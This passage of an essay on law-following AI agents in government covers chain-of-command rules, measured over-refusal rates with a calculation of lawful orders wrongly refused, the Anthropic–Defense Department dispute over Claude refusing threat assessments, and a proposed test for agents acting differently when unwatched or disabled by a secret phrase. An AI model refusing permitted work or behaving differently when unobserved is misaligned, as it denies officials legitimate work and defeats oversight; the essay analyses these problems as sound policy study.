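The rules also rank the people who give instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes OpenAI's "chain of command", in which the company's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. A contractor that built the benefits agency's system would therefore outrank the official who typed a request, and could add instructions that the official never saw. The chain protects against an appointee who types an unlawful order, but not against one who gets the contractor to write the order into the system.

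Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues report results from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The model refused between 85 and 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused, depending on the test, and accepted between 71 and 85 per cent of those it should have accepted.

Mistakes about lawful orders matter a great deal because most orders are lawful. Suppose an agency gives its agents 10,000 instructions, of which 100 are unlawful. At those rates, the agents would refuse 85 to 99 of the unlawful instructions, but also between 1,485 and 2,871 of the 9,900 lawful ones. If the agents objected instead of refusing, and an official needed ten minutes to answer each mistaken objection, the answers would take about 250 to 480 hours, but no lawful instructions would be blocked.

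The real figures could be much better or worse. Testers often choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model would probably refuse fewer ordinary instructions by mistake, and newer models are more capable. But these tests measured whether the model produced forbidden content, and a model that refuses a stranger's request for something harmful may still obey a superior who cites a legal opinion.

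Legal knowledge is a separate problem. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Still, they suggest that an agency should give its AI agents the text of the statutes instead of relying on the model's recall.

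A useful test of obedience would give an agent the same unlawful order from a user and from a superior, with and without a supporting legal opinion, and both whole and split into parts. It would also need to check whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody seems to be watching. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise that problem and the risk that a secret phrase could switch off the agent's limits.

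### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude led to a direct conflict with the U.S. Defense Department. The department had used Claude since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow it to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

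Anthropic's limits went beyond unlawful orders and also covered some autonomous weapons and surveillance that may well be lawful. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance on this scale threatens Americans' privacy.

The department replied that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the government, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept both limits. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the department's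 concern.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as the company recounted in its court petition (Anthropic, 2026). The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| Source of the risk | An adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
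| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: no stay, but a faster hearing |
| Later ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She saw no reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

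The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court refused the stay after weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict". In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department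 had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its public statements.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute treats "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. A buyer can plan around a limit it knows about, but not around hidden sabotage. The majority in effect answered that the statute does not require bad faith, and that a supplier able to restrict its model once could do so again.

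The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Lin's August ruling remained in force, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The word "deems" matters for law-following AI because the department could make the same complaint about a supplier whose model refused an order that the department's lawyers considered lawful. The supplier's good motives would not help. The supplier could reply that no contract can authorise an unlawful act. That would be a stronger defence than Anthropic had, because the Washington court was considering limits on uses that might be lawful. But the supplier might have to show that the order was unlawful, possibly in a case that depended on classified facts.

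### The supplier's power and the government's

Critics of such limits can fairly object that they are chosen by an AI company's staff, who are not elected as the President and Congress are. O'Keefe and colleagues share some of this concern. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 because the company had tried to make its images more varied. They would rather have AI agents follow the law than a company's values, because elected legislatures write laws and courts settle disputes about them.

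This reply works well against limits like Anthropic's two, which Congress did not write, but less well against the supplier's influence over how a model interprets a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Outsiders could then challenge a doubtful interpretation before an agency relied on it.

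Wrongful refusals are a more practical objection. Analysing an intercepted threat is ordinary, lawful intelligence work, so a model that refuses because the message is violent is not following the law. A model that follows the law properly should make fewer such refusals. But if it misreads a statute, every copy makes the same mistake. If one caseworker in a hundred wrongly refuses to process a type of claim, about 1 per cent of those claims are delayed, while an agent that makes the same mistake could delay them all. Agencies would need a quick way for a named official to overrule the agent in doubtful cases.

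The hardest objection to answer is that a government can choose software that does not refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for software that will break the law for its principal, since every legal limit stops the principal from doing something it wants. The Defense Department began replacing Claude within months. An agency with its own copy of a model may not need a new supplier, because it could retrain the model to stop refusing.

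Contract terms of the kind Hegseth wanted would not prevent this. A promise to allow "all lawful uses" bars the supplier from adding further limits. It gives the supplier grounds to complain about an unlawful use, but the supplier may never learn of one, and the term does not require the model to refuse.

### A duty to use only law-following agents

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would therefore place the duty on the government. Congress would fund AI agents only if they follow the law, and an agency would have to prove this by a specified test before deploying them. If every supplier's model had to pass, an agency would gain little by replacing one that refused unlawful orders.

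They feel most strongly about surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and prisons, and would leave out harmless work such as writing leaflets for national parks. Their short list omits benefits, although the longer article includes eligibility decisions among the powers that officials could abuse. Robodebt is a good reason to include benefits.

The longer article adds other ways to enforce the duty. Courts could set aside directives that came from AI henchmen, people harmed by them could sue the federal government, and Congress could require agencies to run AI agents only on chips that block uncertified agents.

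The test would need an independent examiner. If an executive agency ran it, the President could probably dismiss the person in charge. GAO works for Congress and could test agents and publish the results, but after *Bowsher v. Synar* it probably could not decide which agents an agency may use. The examiner would also have to repeat the test whenever the agency retrained an agent or changed its instructions, because an agent that had passed might then follow unlawful orders.

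A condition on funding would give civil servants a legal reason to refuse to pay for agents that had not passed the test, an advantage that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not mention. If Congress barred spending on these agents, paying a supplier for one would be prohibited by law. A certifying officer who approved the payment could have to repay the money, and an employee ordered to approve it could refuse under section 2302. The appointee would then need a person's approval to buy the agent, but not to give it orders afterwards.
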